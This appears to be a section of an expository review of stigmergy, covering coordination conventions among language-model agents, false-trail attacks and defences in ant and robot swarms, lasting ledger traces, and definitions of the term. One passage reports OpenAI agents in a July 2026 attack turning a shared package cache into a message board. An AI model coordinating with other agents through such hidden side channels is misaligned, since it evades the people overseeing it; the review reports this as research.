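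Shared instructions can give learning agents some of the coordination that evolution gives insects. Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short text telling it to avoid any convention that had an equivalent alternative. The agents then consistently removed the wall. The text also made them too cautious in other games, where they kept choosing the safe option instead of building up a convention as they played.

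The newest models coordinate much better with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents up to two hours to write and test a program that would play well with such partners. In the first kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 198 in self-play and 197 in cross-play, and programs by different companies' models also worked well together. Hayler and colleagues had mostly used older models, and their agents wrote each program in a single attempt, so the gain may come partly from testing and revising. Shared knowledge from training may also help, but GPT-6 Astra's programs beat every earlier method even though the model could not name any of the six standard kitchens.

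Written conventions also improved coordination in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with a bot that follows conventions human players use and scores 21.05 when paired with itself. One reinforcement learner scored 24.53 with its own partner but 3.96 with this bot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot when given only the rules, and 20.25 when also given a description of the conventions.

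These agents had instructions to prepare for unfamiliar partners. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A better learner can therefore develop conventions that are harder for outsiders to follow if its training rewards only performance with its own team.

Most of the pheromone learners described so far avoid the problem because a designer fixes what they deposit, as evolution does for insects. The risk is greater when an optimiser also chooses the marking, as Habanero did. In its designs, magenta marks meant different things in different missions, so a robot with the controller from one mission would misread the marks of a team from another.

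### False trails

Nestmates all benefit when one brings back food, so a forager has no reason to lay a false trail for the others. Robots and software agents may have different owners or rewards, so they may have a reason to mislead each other. The false signals that insects encounter come mostly from other species. *Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López et al., 2022) describes slave-making ants that release a "propaganda pheromone", which their victims mistake for an alarm. The colony panics and scatters, and the attackers carry off its pupae.

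Aswale and colleagues simulated such an attack on foraging. A colony of 1,024 ants had one nest and one food source. A few of the ants were "detractors", which laid ordinary food pheromone where there was no food, and the other ants could not tell these trails from real ones. The amount that an ant lays shrinks with the number of steps τ since it last found food:

$$\text{deposit} = 1000\,e^{-0.01\tau}$$

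An ant lays less pheromone the more steps it has taken, falling from 368 units after 100 steps to 50 after 300. A detractor's step count instead starts when it begins to mark and returns to zero whenever it passes the nest. Detractors that stayed near the nest therefore kept laying strong pheromone. They eventually surrounded the nest with trails that led nowhere, and most honest ants could not get out.

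The defence was a second, "cautionary" pheromone. An ant looking for food lays it continuously, in amounts that increase as the ant loses patience with a trail that leads to no food. With the best setting for patience, 250, the amount starts at 1,000 × *e*^(−2.5) = 82 units and reaches 1,000 when the ant's patience runs out. Ants ignore food pheromone wherever the cautionary pheromone is stronger. This resembles the repellent of Pharaoh's ants, except that the mark gets stronger the longer an ant has searched without success.

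| Detractors | How fast false trails fade | Food per honest ant, no defence | With cautionary pheromone, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.74 | – |
| 3.13% | Same as real trails | 0.14 | More than 8 |
| 12.5% | Five times as fast | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 50% | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

In the 3.13% case, 32 ants out of 1,024 cut the harvest by more than 99%. The defence recovered a little over a third of it. The trails fade very slowly, which helps the attackers. At the published settings, a full-strength mark loses one unit a second and would last 1,000 seconds, longer than the 800-second run. In the last row, the warnings faded and the false trails did not, so the warnings never became strong enough. The simulated detractors also never laid warnings on good trails, which would be an obvious way round the defence.

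Digital trails can identify whoever laid them, which chemical trails cannot do. In *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, Luna and Lu (2025) simulated 24 foraging robots and added detractors whose trails led to capture sites. The swarm normally collected about 85% of the resources. This fell to 57.92% with 10% detractors and 43.66% with 50%.

Each trail in their defence records its creator and an expected travel time. If a robot follows a trail and does not return in time, the trail's creator gets a strike, as does every robot whose trails are grouped with it. Five strikes isolate a robot from the swarm, but a follower that comes back late removes a strike or readmits the isolated robots. The defence improved collection by about 16% when 10% of the robots were detractors and 12% when 50% were. Unlike ant trails, these trails are not anonymous,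 and a central program has to compare them all, which brings back the weakness of a central map.

Robots can also profit from lying to each other. Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, simulated 25 robots that told each other the way to food directly, without trails. When one robot passed on directions rotated by 90 degrees, the others collected half as many items, and the liar collected more than they did. One remedy was to make robots sceptical, so that they used new directions only if these resembled their own or a second robot confirmed them. Sceptical robots did almost twice as well as trusting ones under attack, but worse when no robot lied.

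The other remedy was to reward honest information. When a robot delivers an item, it keeps half the reward, and the rest goes to the robots whose directions it used. Robots whose directions agree with many others get a larger share. The rule depends on liars being a minority, since a majority of liars would agree with one another.

An attacker can also read a public rule and stay just within its limits. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) studied robots that join a swarm while it is working and together estimate how much of a floor is white. An earlier system had rejected any estimate more than 0.1 from the swarm's average. A robot that always reported the average minus 0.09 got past this rule and slowly pulled the swarm's estimate down.

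Zakir and colleagues let each robot judge the others by its own method and submit a list of suspects. Any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists had to leave. New members could vote only after contributing enough valid estimates. Requiring ten estimates worked better than requiring one, because the swarm removed at least as many bad robots and fewer honest ones. But the subtle liars still made up about a third of the swarm in one experiment.

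Stigmergy may not always need the colony-like common interest that all these defences try to restore. A reader of an online essay by Heylighen asked how a mechanism suited to ants could help people whose goals conflict, and Heylighen replied that agents need not share their goals. A market gives some support for this. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes Uniswap, a service on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. A Uniswap pool holds reserves of two currencies and lets anyone exchange one for the other. A large trade pushes the pool's price away from the price elsewhere, and a trading bot that detects the gap profits by closing it. The two traders may be rivals and never communicate.

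A trader can create such a gap only by trading, so a false one costs money. Announcements are much cheaper to fake. Paredes García warns that a malicious program can post false events to trick bots into wasting transactions, and the standard precaution is to check each event against the stored state. In Parunak's terms, a marker is easier to fake than a change in the work. Robots that read bricks are harder to fool than robots that read a shared map, though someone could still place a bad brick.

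### Traces that stay

Ants work to lay a trail but not to remove it, because it evaporates. Files, databases and ledgers keep what agents write until someone deletes it. Paredes García gives the example of a blockchain program that lists tasks. If a task expires and nobody pays the fee to change its status, it stays marked "open", and agents may keep trying to claim it indefinitely. The paper compares designs by argument, without measurements, but this problem follows directly from how a ledger works.

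A designer can remedy this by copying evaporation, either storing a deadline with each task or making the reward shrink over time. Suppose a task pays 100 and the payment drops by 2 with every new block (a batch of transactions added to the ledger). An agent with costs of 40 would stop responding after 30 blocks, even if nobody updates the task's status.

A trace can also fade without being rewritten. If an agent stores 64 units with the time of the deposit, and 90% should remain after each step, a reader ten steps later can calculate 64 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 22 units. All readers must use the same formula, and old entries still take up space.

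In *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, a more mathematical companion paper, Paredes García (2026) describes fading and lasting media with one formula:

$$m_{t+1} = D\big(U(m_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here *m* is the state of the medium, *U* is the change made by an agent's action *a*, and *D* is how the medium then changes by itself. For pheromone, *D* multiplies every amount by the fraction that remains, while for an ordinary file it changes nothing.

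The formula also helps to show when a designer can discard information about a trace's age. Suppose two stores contain the same note, one written a minute ago and the other last week. The stores do not need to record the time if agents would act on both notes in the same way, but they do if agents would act only on the recent one. Paredes García proves more generally that a simpler medium is adequate exactly when agents respond identically to all the states it merges.

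Permanence can also be an advantage. A blueprint or a record of a finished job should last, and a correction on a lasting medium can survive as long as the error it corrects, unlike the warnings in the last row of the table. A designer therefore has to decide how long each kind of trace should last, whereas chemistry largely determines this for ants.

### Traces that contain words

An ant reads little more than the strength of a trail. If it could tell 16 strengths apart, one reading would give it at most 4 bits of information. A 100-character note using 26 letters and a space can hold up to about 475 bits. Colonies partly make up for this by using several chemicals, such as one that attracts and one that repels. But no chemical trail can hold a condition, a question or the reason for a warning.

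The difference matters because agents that share a medium for text can switch from leaving traces to exchanging messages without any new equipment. The OpenAI agents that took part in the July 2026 attack had a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software that was not designed for communication. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that the agents noticed which files other agents had fetched, a record left as a by-product of their work, and then used part of the cache as a message board.

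Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2007), in *Trace Signals*, describe an intermediate case in which agents use ordinary traces as signals and so need no dedicated channel. They note that such traces can carry only a limited range of messages. A shared text store largely removes that limit, so choosing one will not prevent complicated exchanges between agents. A store that accepts only numbers, such as a pheromone map, restricts agents more, though they could still agree on a code.

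The richer medium also makes interpretation a problem again. Language models can usually understand a note from an unfamiliar agent, but they lose much of this advantage when they have to invent meanings for lights or numbers, as in the game with the cat and the dog.

### When every change counts as a trace

The blurred line between traces and messages leads to the objection that "stigmergy" is too broad a term. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, applies one definition to ant trails, chemical reactions and Wikipedia edits. In the axiomatic account, a trace is any visible feature of the changed medium that can affect a later observation. In a Dec-POMDP, every agent's action can change the state, and the other agents' observations depend on the state. By this standard, almost every multi-agent task is stigmergic, including two cars braking for each other,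 unless the agents cannot affect what the others observe. Calling a task stigmergic therefore cannot explain why one team coordinates better than another.

Requiring the change to outlast the action excludes some of these cases, such as the cars. Parunak also requires agents to have limited abilities and to sense and change only their own surroundings. The environment can then grow without overwhelming any of them. A small group in which every agent sees the whole state would not qualify.

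Other researchers ask why an agent left the trace. In *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi (2009) simulated three stages. At first, agents look for resources individually. Then each adjusts to what the others are doing, which it can infer from their traces. Finally, agents act partly to send a message about which resources are available in a risky environment. For example, if foragers drop the stalks of the plants they eat, a newcomer that sees a stalk can infer that others ate this plant. If foragers began to drop stalks where newcomers would find them, the stalks would become signals.

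Tummolini and colleagues call the earlier stage stigmergic self-adjustment and the later one stigmergic communication. *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016) is narrower because it covers only intentional markers. It uses an earlier description of such a marker as "a sign left as a signal that means something to others". Footprints and termite heaps would not count as such markers.

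The axiomatic account allows many kinds of trace but places two restrictions on agents. An agent's response may depend only on what it observes in the medium, which separates stigmergy from control by a central planner, and the same observation must always lead to the same response. An Argentine ant at a fork does not strictly fit, because it chooses at random with odds set by the pheromone, and Paredes García leaves randomised rules outside the present theory. Ants with individual memory do not fit either, nor does a learner whose policy is still changing, unless each version of its policy counts as a new agent.

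These definitions classify a worn path, a price and a note in a shared file differently.

| Case | Does the trace prompt later action? | Did someone leave it to inform others? | Does the response depend only on the medium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn path across a lawn | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if walkers go by the path alone |
| Price gap in a Uniswap pool | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Note in a shared file | Yes, if another agent uses it | Sometimes | Not for an agent that remembers its own steps |

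Walkers flatten the grass because they want to get across, and the flattened grass attracts more walkers. This is self-adjustment, but it would become communication if someone made a path to show others the way. The path also meets Parunak's condition, because each walker sees and changes only the nearby ground.

The trading bot fits the axiomatic account less easily because it has to compare the pool's price with the price elsewhere, so its response depends on something outside the pool. The medium could be enlarged to include the outside market, but the same move would make any system fit, which was the original objection. Paredes García accepts a similar boundary in the ledger paper, where bots that also react to transactions waiting for confirmation fall outside the strict definition because those transactions are not yet part of the ledger. The pool's price is also visible to every agent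 at once, so it does not meet Parunak's condition of limited local sensing.

The scratchpad experiment shows why the note is harder to classify. The store never changed after the first round of writing, yet agent 0 went on to take different actions because it remembered what it had already done. A rule that maps the medium's state to an action cannot describe this agent unless the agent's memory counts as part of the medium. Agent 0 probably wrote the note for its own use, so its partner succeeded through self-adjustment. The requests on the July message board were communication, although they too were text in a store.

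Abrahamsson and colleagues count any read of another agent's entry as the smallest possible stigmergic event. They count it as coordination in a stricter sense only if the agent reads the value it needed. Agent 1's accidental read meets only the first standard.

The objection is right that calling a system stigmergic in the widest sense tells us little about it. A more specific and useful claim is that agents would act differently if a particular trace were missing or altered. An experimenter can test this in each of the three cases, for example by giving agents private stores, closing a price gap by hand, or reseeding the lawn to see where people walk. Walkers might take the same line over the fresh grass because it is the shortest, in which case the path was never coordinating them.
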